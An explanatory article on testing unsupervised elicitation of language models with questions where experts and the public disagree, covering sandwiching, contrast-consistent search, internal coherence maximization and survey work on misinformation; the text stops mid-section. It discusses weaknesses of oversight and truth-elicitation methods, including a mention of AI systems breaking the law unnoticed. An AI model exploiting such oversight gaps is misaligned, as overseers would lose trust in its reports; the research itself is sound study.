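# Questions on Which Experts and the Public Disagree, as a Test of Label-Free Elicitation

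## Why expert–lay disagreement is used in place of superhuman knowledge

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Developers first train it on this task alone, which produces a *base model*. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it extends the opening lines of a news story into more of the story, and it follows a question written in the style of a web forum with something like a forum reply, which may or may not be correct.

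People have two ordinary ways of getting more useful behaviour out of a base model. They can put instructions or worked examples into the *prompt*, the text that the model receives and continues. Or they can *fine-tune* the model, which means changing the model itself by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Chatbots are base models that developers have fine-tuned, largely on answers that people wrote and on people's judgments of which answer is better.

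Relying on human judgments sets a limit, because a model can learn people's mistakes along with everything else. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) argues that human supervision gets less reliable as tasks get harder, and that good supervision may be impossible to obtain for models with superhuman abilities. In *label-free elicitation*, which most papers call unsupervised elicitation, researchers try to get a model's best answers on a task without any human-provided correct answers. They typically search for a set of answers that fit together according to the model's own predictions. They usually start from a base model, since fine-tuning on human judgments would bring back the influence they want to avoid.

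### The grading problem

It is hard to test whether a label-free method works on questions where the model knows more than people do. Suppose a model could tell which of two untried compounds will damage the liver, and no toxicologist could. The method's answer may reflect the model's best judgment or may be a plausible guess, and the toxicologists would not know enough to tell which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write that on superhuman tasks humans would be "poor proxies for ground truth". Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, add that the failures would go unnoticed. If someone used a label-free method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways no human would notice, nobody would learn that the method was inadequate until something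 went badly wrong.

One partial way around this is to look for contradictions, as Fluri and colleagues did. They found a chess engine giving opposite valuations to equivalent positions, and GPT-4 forecasting sports records that get worse over time. Checks like these need no answer key, but a set of answers can be consistent and still wrong. A model that repeated popular beliefs might well pass.

Another workaround is to use a task that people do badly but whose true answers happen to be on record. Wen and colleagues used a collection of blog posts whose writers had stated their gender. Given two posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the man's. Five human annotators scored 60 percent on a sample of test pairs, where guessing would score 50. The label-free method scored 80 percent, the same as the model scored with *golden labels*, which are correct answers supplied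 by researchers. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels scored lower.

Asking a model who wrote each blog post directly tests whether label-free elicitation works on superhuman knowledge, but suitable records are scarce. The task also lacks widely repeated false answers, which matter in real use. No body of writing names the wrong author for each post, whereas questions about medicine or economics often have a common false answer that the model could give instead of the truth.

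### Experts in place of the missing grader

Nobody can grade a model that knows more than all of humanity, but a physician can grade a model that knows more medicine than a layperson. Researchers therefore use people without training in a subject to stand in for humanity, and specialists to stand in for the grader who does not yet exist. They score the method under test against the answers that the specialists agree on, called the *expert key*. The method has no access to this key.

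*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025), a paper on models that go along with whatever a user's question presupposes, includes a handful of everyday questions, one of which is why veins look blue. A familiar answer is that blood without oxygen is blue. Physiologists answer that blood is always red, though darker once it has given up its oxygen, and that veins look blue because of the way skin and tissue absorb and scatter light. If the first answer is the one untrained people most often give, it is the *lay answer*, and the question is a *divergent item*, meaning that the most common lay answer differs from the expert key. A label-free method that gets the model to switch to the physiologists' answer without a physiologist's help has done, on a small scale, what people would want it to do on questions that no human can answer.

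A survey is needed to show that lay people disagree with experts on a question. One of these questions asks what happens to a person who swallows watermelon seeds (they pass through), and it is doubtful that most adults believe the myth, even though it is famous. The relevant measure is the *lay–expert gap*, the share of experts who give the expert answer minus the share of lay people who do.

### Sandwiching, 2021 and 2022

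The idea entered AI safety research as a way to study human supervisors. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed *sandwiching*, in which researchers choose a task on which a model has more ability than one group of people and less than another. The less able group tries to get the model to do the task well without help from the more able group, who only check the result at the end. Cotra's example was medical advice. A model like GPT-3 had learned from far more medical research than any one clinician, but also from a lot of debunked research and social media chatter. The test would be whether people with no medical training could get only sound advice from it without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. The ban on help makes the exercise informative because people supervising a superhuman model will have no more able group to ask.

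*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first version of this experiment, a simplified one run at the AI company Anthropic. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. The experiment used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests comprehension of short stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they could not read the whole story.

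Ten people took part, five on each task. Each answered 100 questions while chatting freely with a 52-billion-parameter assistant model and another 100 without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 written-out chains of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
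| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, from earlier publications | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did much better than either did alone, even though the participants could not be sure when the model was right. They answered the assisted questions first, so any practice effect would have shrunk the difference.

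Still, on each task one participant did far better unaided than the other four (84 percent against 57 on MMLU). Bowman and colleagues dropped both from the results, because the design needs non-experts who know less than the model. The expert side of the design was weaker still, because no experts took part. The team scored answers against the existing keys, and the 90 percent for MMLU is the benchmark creators' estimate of what a committee of experts would get. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, feedback that won't be available with a superhuman model. When the pooled vote on an MMLU question was at maximum confidence, it was right only 81 percent of the time.

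Researchers have continued to build experiments of this type. *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. Experts confirmed that each question has one clearly correct answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses three expert-level exams, chosen because leading models still got many of the questions wrong. Sandwiching requires a model that performs worse than the experts, so the questions must get harder as models improve.

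### Taking the supervisor away

Label-free testing keeps the expert answer key from sandwiching but removes the lay supervisor, so nobody chats with the model or chooses among its replies. Wen has complained in an online comment that people treat elicitation and scalable oversight as the same problem when they are distinct, and the role of lay people shows the difference. In sandwiching, lay people introduce errors as supervisors, by accepting false claims that sound right. Label-free testing has no such participants, so it may seem odd that lay opinion matters.

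Expert–lay disagreement matters because a base model learns from text that contains both popular and expert beliefs. Web pages and forum posts repeat that blood without oxygen is blue, and the model learns to predict such sentences along with the physiologists' ones. A set of answers that all follow popular belief can be about as consistent as a set that all follow expert opinion, so a label-free method may settle on either. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) found that existing methods seemed to pick up whatever feature was most prominent in a model's internal activity, which need not be knowledge. Canavan and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a wider range of methods. They list human beliefs among the features that could be more *salient* than truth, meaning that the model more readily treats them as the thing it is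 supposed to label.

Label-free elicitation involves no human readers, so it needs different questions from sandwiching. Bowman's participants failed the QuALITY questions because they ran out of time. That makes the questions suitable for sandwiching, but a time limit on human readers has no effect on a label-free method, and there is no popular misreading of the stories for the model to have learned. Many MMLU questions have a similar weakness. People who have never studied a subject may simply guess, and scattered guesses, unlike a shared false belief, leave no rival answer in the training text.

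In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced an early label-free method called contrast-consistent search. Burns wrote that year that the results did not show the method could recover superhuman knowledge, and that the work was "bottlenecked on good evaluation setups" for finding out. He argued that success on questions people can answer is still some evidence about questions they cannot, because a method that makes no use of human judgment has no obvious reason to fail where people do.

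The argument depends on the model representing truth separately from human opinion, and Burns himself suspected that language models of the time represented little beyond what a human would say is true. When everybody agrees with the experts on a question, no score can distinguish the two. Questions on which experts and the public disagree can distinguish truth from what most people would say, but not from what experts would say, and the experts' answer is usually somewhere in the training text. The text contains no correct answer for a fact that nobody has discovered, so these questions remain an imperfect substitute for superhuman knowledge, however they are chosen.

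### What the questions have to be like

A question can stand in for superhuman knowledge only if specialists agree on the answer, since otherwise there is no key to score against, and most lay people get it wrong, preferably in the same way. Researchers can establish both by asking enough people. The model must also plausibly know the expert answer, which is harder to establish. If it never learned why veins look blue, no elicitation method will bring out the explanation, and a low score reflects a gap in the training text rather than a flaw in the method.

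Bowman and colleagues consider a model capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning or a prompt with a modest number of good examples, makes it perform well. If such a model does badly when simply asked, it has the ability, but asking doesn't bring it out. In the 2022 experiment, putting only five solved MMLU questions in the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 57 to 62 percent. In label-free work, the accuracy a model reaches with golden labels is the *supervised ceiling*, which label-free methods try to match.

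Daniel Filan's *my unsupervised elicitation challenge* (2026) illustrates the distinction. It invited people who knew no Greek to get Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to complete a fill-in-the-blank exercise from an introductory Ancient Greek textbook. Filan, who did the grading, had been studying the language for a week, which was enough to see that the model made mistakes. The errors were in the accents, which change with the neighbouring words. The model had evidently learned the rules, because when Filan translated the passage into English and asked for it back in Greek, every accent was correct. Yet none of the twenty-odd submissions that he describes in his *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* succeeded with that model. Most contestants told it to check its own work, or generated many attempts and had it choose the best. Filan's impression was that these methods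 did worse on average than the plain prompt.

The exercise is not a divergent item, since people who don't know Greek have no opinion about its accents. But it meets the third condition better than most questions do, because Filan had separate evidence that the answer was there to elicit. Slightly over a week after he announced the challenge, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which solved the exercise in one attempt once he turned on its reasoning mode, so he retired it.

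## How a label-free method settles on the popular or the expert answer

A label-free method never sees an answer key, so something else must determine whether it gives the lay or the expert answer on a divergent item. A toy set of four questions helps show what that is. Suppose a survey found that most people give the answers in the middle column.

| Question | Lay answer | Expert key |
|---|---|---|
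| Is blood blue before it picks up oxygen? | Yes | No |
| Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Yes | No |
| Do a hammer and a feather fall equally fast in a vacuum? | No | Yes |
| Is the Earth closer to the Sun in January than in July? | No | Yes |

Each of the four questions yields two statements, one for "yes" and one for "no", and the method has to mark all eight as true or false. Logic requires only that exactly one statement in each pair is true. The questions are logically independent, since the colour of blood has no bearing on the capital of Pennsylvania, so 2⁴ = 16 sets of labels pass a check for contradictions. These are the lay column, the expert key and fourteen mixtures of the two.

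### Contrast-consistent search

A language model may write a common misconception, but its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, might still hold information about what is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search, which looks for that information in four steps without relying on what the model writes.

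1. Answer each question both ways, which gives a *contrast pair*: "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? Yes" (call it x⁺) and the same question followed by "No" (x⁻).
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Normalise the activations. The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word, so subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No".
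4. Train a *probe*, a small formula that turns the normalised activations into a number p between 0 and 1, read as the probability that the statement is true. The model itself doesn't change.

Training a probe normally takes correct answers. Here the probe learns by minimising a loss that refers only to its own outputs, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

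The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, so the method adds a second term, the confidence loss, which is 0.25 per question for such a probe. The confidence loss alone would also fail, since a probe could make it zero by assigning probability 0 to both statements, but the consistency loss for that probe is 1. After training, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

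On the blood question, a probe that follows lay opinion gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0, and a probe that follows the physiologists gives the reverse. Both terms of the loss are zero for either probe. Farquhar and colleagues prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for any way of sorting a set of questions into two groups, even at random, some probe sorts them that way with the lowest possible loss. The proof doesn't show that a simple probe could read every such sorting off a real model's activations, or that training would find it. The sorting that training finds depends on what stands out in the activations.

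The loss also doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups of statements is the true one. If a probe swaps true and false throughout, the consistency loss stays the same, and so does the total loss when the probe is confident. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the test answers and kept the better score. On most question sets, this gives the method only a little help from the answer key. On a set made up only of two-option divergent items, it invalidates the test, because the popular answer is always the opposite of the expert answer, and a probe that tracked popular belief perfectly would score 100 percent.

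Adding questions on which everybody agrees, such as whether cats are mammals, solves that problem. Burns and colleagues also mention a way to orient a probe without labels, by joining statements with "and", though they left it out of their evaluations. An example is "Blood is blue before it picks up oxygen, and the Earth is closer to the Sun in January than in July." Lay people reject this sentence because of the January claim, and experts reject it because of the blue-blood claim. A probe that tracks the truth should therefore group the sentence with the blue-blood claim, while one that tracks lay belief should group it with the January claim.

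### What stands out in the activations

Burns and colleagues had some reason to expect truth to stand out. A standard statistical technique that finds the direction in which the contrast pairs differ most did nearly as well as their method, and a handful of pairs was often enough for training. But their datasets covered tasks such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of news articles, where no popular false answer competes with the right one. They came closest to introducing a competing false answer when they began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, which lowered the accuracy of one model's written answers but not the probe's. But correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the model may have been reacting to an unfamiliar format rather than to the falsehoods.

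Farquhar and colleagues added a rival opinion to film reviews. Each review got a line saying that a character called Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random, and the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. Probes trained without labels then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers concede that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the text matched, which doesn't require representing anyone's beliefs.

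A second version is closer to the toy set. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice classified texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave a wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. Someone with a popular misconception is roughly similar, being reliable in general but wrong on one subject. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's answer and the rest gave the correct topic, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. The simpler clustering methods mostly gave the correct topic.

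Real data can contain competing features like this without anybody planting them. Canavan and colleagues used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labeled for both accuracy and political stance, with the two labels uncorrelated. Every method's labels matched stance better than accuracy when the prompt asked for stance, and nearly all still did when it asked for accuracy. The exceptions were some of the methods that pooled many probes into one verdict. The model was small, Llama 3.1 8B, and accuracy might stand out more in a larger one. Still, the experiment suggests that prompting for accuracy isn't always enough to make a label-free method sort statements by accuracy.

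The wording of the prompt can make some difference. Farquhar and colleagues also tried TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and added a preamble about a professor who answers carefully "without falling prey to any common myths". This made the unsupervised probes more accurate in the largest model they tested, but there was no such clear pattern in the other models. In the toy set, a preamble like this may move a probe from the lay column towards the expert one. However, someone must still choose the preamble, and without an answer key they can't check whether it helped.

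Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to remove rival features before training. They grouped the activations into clusters and normalised each cluster separately, which removes whatever separates the clusters. This suits planted distractions, but its effect on lay belief is less clear, since no label marks a feature as misleading. Canavan and colleagues tried it in side experiments and saw no reason to change their conclusions.

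### Internal coherence maximization

Wen and colleagues rely more on predictability than on logic. Their method, internal coherence maximization, works with the model's predictions of text and not with its activations. It presents each statement followed by "I think this claim is", and the label is the next word, "True" or "False". Using ordinary words settles which side is which, because the model has learned how people use them. The method then searches for the set of labels D with the highest score:

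$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot P(D) - I(D)$$

I(D) counts contradictions, such as two incompatible answers that both carry the label "True". P(D) is the *mutual predictability* of the labels. To calculate it, the program hides one label, shows the model all the other statements with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities:

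$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here x is a statement, y its label and θ the model. The score is high when the labels follow one pattern that lets the model predict each label from the others. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, which heavily favours predictability. The eight statements in the toy set might score as follows, using invented probabilities.

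| Labels | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lay | 0.90 | −0.84 | 0 | −42 |
| All expert | 0.80 | −1.79 | 0 | −89 |
| Two questions lay, two expert | 0.50 | −5.55 | 0 | −277 |
| Everything "True" | 0.95 | −0.41 | 8 | −29 |

The mixture scores much worse than either column because it follows no recognisable pattern. The method rules out most of the sixteen consistent sets for the same reason, which is its main advantage over contrast-consistent search. Of the two columns that remain, the lay column scores higher only because the made-up numbers make popular opinion easier to predict. Swapping 0.9 and 0.8 would make the expert column score higher.

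The last row wins outright, though it is nonsense. It has four contradictory pairs, each counted twice, but a penalty of 8 is small next to a predictability term multiplied by 50. Wen and colleagues ran into this problem in practice, and so their search repairs contradictions as it goes instead of relying on the penalty. It works like this:

1. Label a few statements at random, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
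2. Pick another statement, preferably one that has a logical link to a statement already labelled. It may also be one that has a label, so that the search can correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of all the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the two statements and keep the one with the highest score.
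5. If U has risen, keep the change. If it has fallen by an amount Δ, keep the change anyway with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

Step 5 borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation technique that accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck. If a change lowers the score by 10 points, the method keeps it 37 percent of the time at the start and less than 1 percent of the time by the hundredth round.

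Step 3 matters most for divergent items. Suppose the search has already given lay labels to the questions on blood, Philadelphia and the feather, and now reaches the one about January. The prompt already contains three popular errors, so a model that predicts text well should give a higher probability to another. The search will choose the expert label only if the model's evidence about the Earth's orbit outweighs this pattern. Three expert labels would favor another expert label in the same way, so the random start could in principle decide the result.

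Wen and colleagues tested the worst case on TruthfulQA by starting the search with eight wrong labels. Accuracy fell only moderately, because later rounds corrected the early mistakes. That is encouraging, but the contradiction rule may have helped on this benchmark. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues explain in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the rule drew on the answer key. It required two answers to a question to share a label exactly when the key gives them the same one. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. The rule forces all four to be labeled true or all four to be labeled false, so if the model is sure that one of them is wrong, the other three also get the correct label.

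Searching for predictable labels can find only patterns that already mean something to the model. Wen and colleagues tested this by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than chance. Expert opinion is less arbitrary, but it also has to be salient to the model for the method to find it. If the model associates the word "True" with what people generally say, the search will settle on the popular answer.

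### A cheaper version

Each check of mutual predictability runs the model once for every label already in the set. Labelling 256 statements therefore takes at least 33,000 runs, which took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four high-end processors. Using the published code, they could not reproduce the method's results on two datasets, where the labels improved for a while and then got worse.

They found that *bootstrapped few-shot prompting* achieves much of the same result with less compute. The model first labels a batch of statements without any examples. The program draws eight of these labelled statements, half marked true and half false, and puts them in the prompt as examples for labelling a new batch. Statements from that batch then become the examples for the next, with up to 128 in a prompt. The program never calculates mutual predictability, but the labels tend to become more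 predictable because the model chooses new ones with earlier ones in its prompt.

If the model starts by giving the lay answer to most divergent items, most of the worked examples will be popular errors, and the next round will probably contain more. One variant passes on only the labels in which the model is most confident. On TruthfulQA those were considerably more accurate than average, which suggests that the model may be more confident in truths than in myths. But this variant's advantage over plain bootstrapping mostly disappeared after a second round. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect such simple techniques to bring out superhuman knowledge, citing as an example cases where "some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong".

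### The surprisingly popular answer

People who pool human opinions have long faced a similar difficulty, since a majority can be wrong and there may be no answer key. Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that can overturn a majority. Everyone answers the question and predicts how other people will answer, and the rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

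McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, use the Philadelphia question to explain the reasoning with two possible worlds. Philadelphia is the capital in one world and not in the other, and people at first consider the two equally likely. Each person has a piece of evidence for one or the other. Evidence for Philadelphia, such as the fact that it is a big, famous city, is common in both worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 80 percent of people would have this evidence, and 70 percent have it even though it isn't. These percentages come from a general illustration in the paper, not from a survey about Pennsylvania.

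Someone with the pro-Philadelphia evidence calculates the chance that Philadelphia is the capital as 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), about 53 percent, and votes yes. Someone with the opposite evidence gets 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 40 percent, and votes no. The capital is Harrisburg, so 70 percent of people have the pro-Philadelphia evidence and vote yes, and the majority is wrong.

The rule uses the predictions to correct the majority's mistake. No voter is certain which world they are in, so everyone predicts a yes vote between 70 and 80 percent. Yes voters predict 75.3 percent on average and no voters 74 percent, for an overall average of 74.9 percent. The actual yes vote is 70 percent, about five points lower than predicted, so the no vote is about five points higher than predicted and the rule picks no. Had Philadelphia been the capital, 80 percent would have voted yes against a prediction of about 75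 percent, and the rule would have picked yes.

This depends on the informed minority knowing that they are a minority. People commonly overestimate how many others share their view, and the model allows for a moderate amount of this, because one's own opinion is some evidence about other people's. If the effect is strong, the rule fails. Suppose the 70 percent who vote yes predict a yes vote of 80 percent, while the informed 30 percent predict only 40. The average prediction is 68 percent, so yes, with 70 percent of the vote, is surprisingly popular, and the rule selects the misconception.

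To use the rule on a language model, researchers would need to separately measure its own answer and the answer it expects people to give. This is difficult with a base model, because its answer is already a prediction of what somebody would write. If both measurements are 70 percent yes, there is no difference for the rule to use.

### Burns's argument about truth-like features

Burns hoped that the two readings would be distinguishable inside the model. In an essay accompanying the 2022 work, he discussed what he called truth-like features, which are patterns in a model's activations that obey the logic of true and false. "What a human would say" is one, and he accepted that contrast-consistent search might find it instead of the model's own view, which researchers wanted. But he argued that a model would consistently represent only a few such features. Knowing whether people would call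 a statement true helps predict almost any text, while knowing Bill Gates's opinion of it helps only with text about him.

If so, the problem would be manageable if three more hypotheses also held: researchers can find all the truth-like features, one of those features represents whether the statement is actually true, and researchers can pick that one out without labels. Burns guessed that researchers would choose among two to eight candidates in the last step, and thought that even a thousand or so might not be much harder.

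The most direct objection was to the claim that the features are few. Farquhar and colleagues argue that there is good reason to expect a model trained on the internet to represent the beliefs of many groups, including political camps, cultures, famous people and the followers of particular superstitions. There is also a geometrical objection. If a model stored each of the four toy facts along a separate direction in its activations, a simple probe could reproduce any of the sixteen sets of labels, and with hundreds of facts the number of possible label sets would be astronomical. Defenders of Burns can answer that most of those probes would not match any feature the model uses in its own computation. This seems right, but contrast-consistent search can't test for it, because its loss is the same whether or not a probe matches such a feature.

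To find all the features, Burns suggested searching for one probe with a low loss and then for another whose answers are uncorrelated with those of the first. Whether this can find both the lay and the expert answers depends on the questions. On everyday questions the two nearly always agree, so a probe for one would count as a copy of the other. On the toy set they always disagree, so the second probe would be the first with its answers reversed. The two are uncorrelated when they disagree on half the questions, so a test set for this purpose should mix divergent and non-divergent questions about equally.

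Burns's argument for the next hypothesis, that some feature represents actual truth, starts from a prompt full of correct answers to very hard questions. A good enough model should continue with more correct answers, which requires tracking which answers are correct. But a model could predict the same text by tracking what the most reliable authors would write. The toy set, like any set scored against experts' answers, can't show whether a model is tracking the truth or what those authors would write.

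To pick out the right feature, Burns proposed asking questions that only a superhuman model could answer. On these questions, a feature for what humans would say should give roughly even odds, while a feature for the model's own view should give a confident answer. This test fails on the toy questions because the public is confident and wrong. People can be confident about hard questions too, especially when they don't realise they are missing something. Burns's answer was that researchers can choose questions on which people have no opinion.

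A version of this could work today on lay and expert views. Researchers would find the candidate probes on a mixed set of questions, then try them on technical questions that mean nothing to most people, such as which of two enzymes acts first in a reaction. Only the probe for lay opinion should give probabilities near 50 percent, so researchers could discard it without an answer key.

Another option is to require consistent answers across related questions, as well as requiring that "yes" and "no" exclude each other. For example, someone who thinks that the Earth is nearest the Sun in July, because July is hot, also has to explain why Australia has its summer in January. This would count against the lay answers wherever popular beliefs contradict one another. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that extra consistency rules will be enough, because a model can represent another person's beliefs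 as consistently as it represents the facts. That worry applies most strongly to experts, whose beliefs are more consistent than most people's.

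## Ignorance and misconception as two kinds of gap

Each of the four toy questions has a popular wrong answer, which a label-free method could follow instead of the correct one. Lay people also get many questions wrong without agreeing on a wrong answer. Suppose 95 percent of specialists choose option A on each of the two questions below, and the public divides as follows in a survey (the percentages are invented).

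| Question | A (expert key) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four enzymes acts first in a certain reaction? | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Why do veins look blue? | 25 | 65 | 5 | 5 |

The lay–expert gap is 70 points on both the enzyme question and the veins question. Most people have never heard of the enzymes, so their wrong answers vary. This is an *ignorance gap*. On the veins question, most people give the same wrong answer, which makes it a *misconception gap*.

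Suppose a question has m options and a share c of lay people choose the expert key. Under pure ignorance, c is close to 1/m and the wrong options get about equal shares. Under a misconception, one wrong option gets a larger share than c, so the question is a divergent item. On most real questions, some people know the answer, some guess and some are sure of something false.

### Correcting for guessing

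Test designers have a standard formula for estimating how many people know an answer. Suppose that a share K know it and that everybody else picks at random. The random pickers hit the right option one time in m, so c = K + (1 − K)/m, which rearranges to:

$$K = \frac{c - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

If 40 percent of people get a four-option question right, K is 0.15/0.75, or 20 percent. If 25 percent do, K is zero, and if 20 percent do, K is −0.05/0.75, or about −7 percent. The share of people who know the answer can't be negative, so the assumption of random guessing must be wrong. Something is drawing people away from the correct option, most likely a misconception.

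Small samples can produce such a score by luck. If 50 people guess blindly, the chance that ten or fewer answer correctly is about 25 percent, but if 500 people guess, the chance that 100 or fewer do is less than 1 percent.

Even with a large sample, K is a crude measure because it doesn't show how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose 20 percent of people choose the key. If 70 percent chose B, there is a strong rival answer, but if the three wrong options got about 27 percent each, the key only looks slightly implausible. K can also be positive when a misconception is common. If 30 percent of people choose the key and 60 percent choose B, K is plus 7 percent, although twice as many people hold the false answer as the true one.

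Two-option questions are the worst case, since all the wrong answers go to the same option. *Americans' Attitudes Toward the Affordable Care Act*, by Gross, Stark and colleagues, reports a 2012 survey that asked 1,334 American adults whether each of 18 provisions was in the 2010 health-care law. One was the notorious "death panels", committees that would decide whether people get medical care. The law contains no such committees, and 54 percent of respondents answered correctly, which gives a K of plus 9 percent. Another provision, new fees for health insurance companies, was in the law but got much less public discussion. Only 44 percent answered correctly, for a K of minus 11 percent.

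Those figures may reflect guesses by people who had never heard of the insurance fees and supposed that they weren't in the law. This seems more likely than the face-value reading, that the public had a misconception about the fees and none about death panels. Guessers don't always split evenly, and on a two-option question a shared guess produces the same answers as a shared belief.

### What a hard question set can test

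If a tenth of the public knows the answer to each of a hundred four-option questions and everyone else guesses, lay people will average 32.5 percent, so the set looks hard. But on every question, the expert answer gets 32.5 percent of the votes and each wrong option gets 22.5 percent. In a large enough survey, the expert answer is the most common one every time, so a method that only reproduced the most popular answer would score 100 percent. The same method would score zero on a hundred questions like the one about veins, where the most popular answer is wrong.

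The same difference affects internal coherence maximization, the label-free method of Wen and colleagues described above, which favours labels that a model can predict from one another. Labels copied from people guessing about enzymes would follow no pattern, and would score about as badly as the half-lay, half-expert mixture in the toy example. Public opinion could not mislead the method on such questions, because the public has no opinion on them. The method could still fail if the model never learned the biochemistry, or if the search settled on an irrelevant feature, such as how technical an option sounds.

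A good score on an ignorance set is evidence that a method can bring out specialised knowledge, which Filan's Greek exercise was meant to test. It is very little evidence that the method resists popular error, even if lay people scored very low on the set. Surveys are also only indirect evidence of what a model has read, so how often a popular error appears in the training text has to be measured separately.

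### Uninformed and misinformed people

In *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, the political scientists Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) call people *uninformed* if they hold no belief about a fact and *misinformed* if they confidently hold a false one. Uninformed people presumably answer at random, so their errors cancel out in a poll. Misinformed people may share the same error, which would shift the result.

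To distinguish ignorance from misconception, Kuklinski and colleagues asked about 300 Illinois residents six factual questions about welfare, each with five options, and how confident they were in each answer. Only 10 percent correctly answered that welfare took 1 percent of the federal budget, whereas 20 percent would have done so by guessing at random. On most of the questions, the people who were furthest off were also the most confident. For example, 74 percent of those who thought that 25 percent of American families were on welfare were very or fairly confident in their answer, compared with 47 percent of those who chose the correct figure of 7 percent.

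The budget question was the exception, and people who got it right were slightly more confident than those who got it wrong. When the researchers later asked a group of students the question without giving any options, nearly everyone erred in the same direction, but the estimates ranged from 1 to 48 percent, and the most common was 16.

Guay's (2021) Duke University dissertation, *Misinformed?*, offers an explanation that doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief. When people are uncertain about a quantity, they tend to overestimate it if it is small and underestimate it if it is large. Guay tested this account on estimates of the size of 42 demographic groups by 35,000 people in 22 countries, and it compared well with other explanations. On this account, people who have never thought about welfare spending will overestimate a true figure of 1 percent. Someone building a test set could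 turn that into a divergent item by asking whether the figure is above 5 percent. Most people would get it wrong, but that wouldn't show that they had all picked up the same myth.

Estimates of misinformation are much lower when they take into account how confident people are in their answers. Pasek, Sood and Krosnick (2015), in *Misinformed About the Affordable Care Act?*, count a wrong answer as a misperception only if the person is confident in it. In two nationally representative surveys, confident wrong answers were far less common than wrong answers overall. Guay also adjusted for differences in how people use confidence scales, and found that the misperceptions people report in surveys are four times more likely to be uncertain guesses than firm beliefs.

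The ratio varies a great deal from question to question, as some figures in an unfinished working paper show. Luskin and Sood (2018), in *The Waters of Casablanca*, gave half of an online sample ordinary multiple-choice questions with a "don't know" option. The other half rated each statement from 0, definitely false, to 10, definitely true. On a question about greenhouse gases, 59.6 percent chose "damaging the ozone layer", while the other two wrong options got 1.6 and 0.5 percent. That is about as concentrated as wrong answers get. And 41 percent of the other group gave the ozone statement a 10, so many people firmly believed it. (The key is shakier than it looks, since chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer and are also greenhouse gases.)

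The same survey also asked what the health-care law contained, and the wrong answers were more scattered, at 18.6, 7.1 and 6.0 percent. At most 8.2 percent of the other group gave any one of these false statements a 10. In a second survey, 17.5 percent said Barack Obama was a Muslim when asked to choose between Muslim and Christian, but only 4.7 percent rated the claim definitely true.

### Asking the same people twice

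A person can claim to be certain without being so. To test for this, Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, had respondents choose an answer and say how sure they were, from 50 percent (a coin toss) to 100 percent. Weeks or months later, Graham asked the same questions again and measured the probability respondents gave to their original answer. Someone with a firm belief should stay near 100 percent, while someone who was guessing should drop to about 50 percent.

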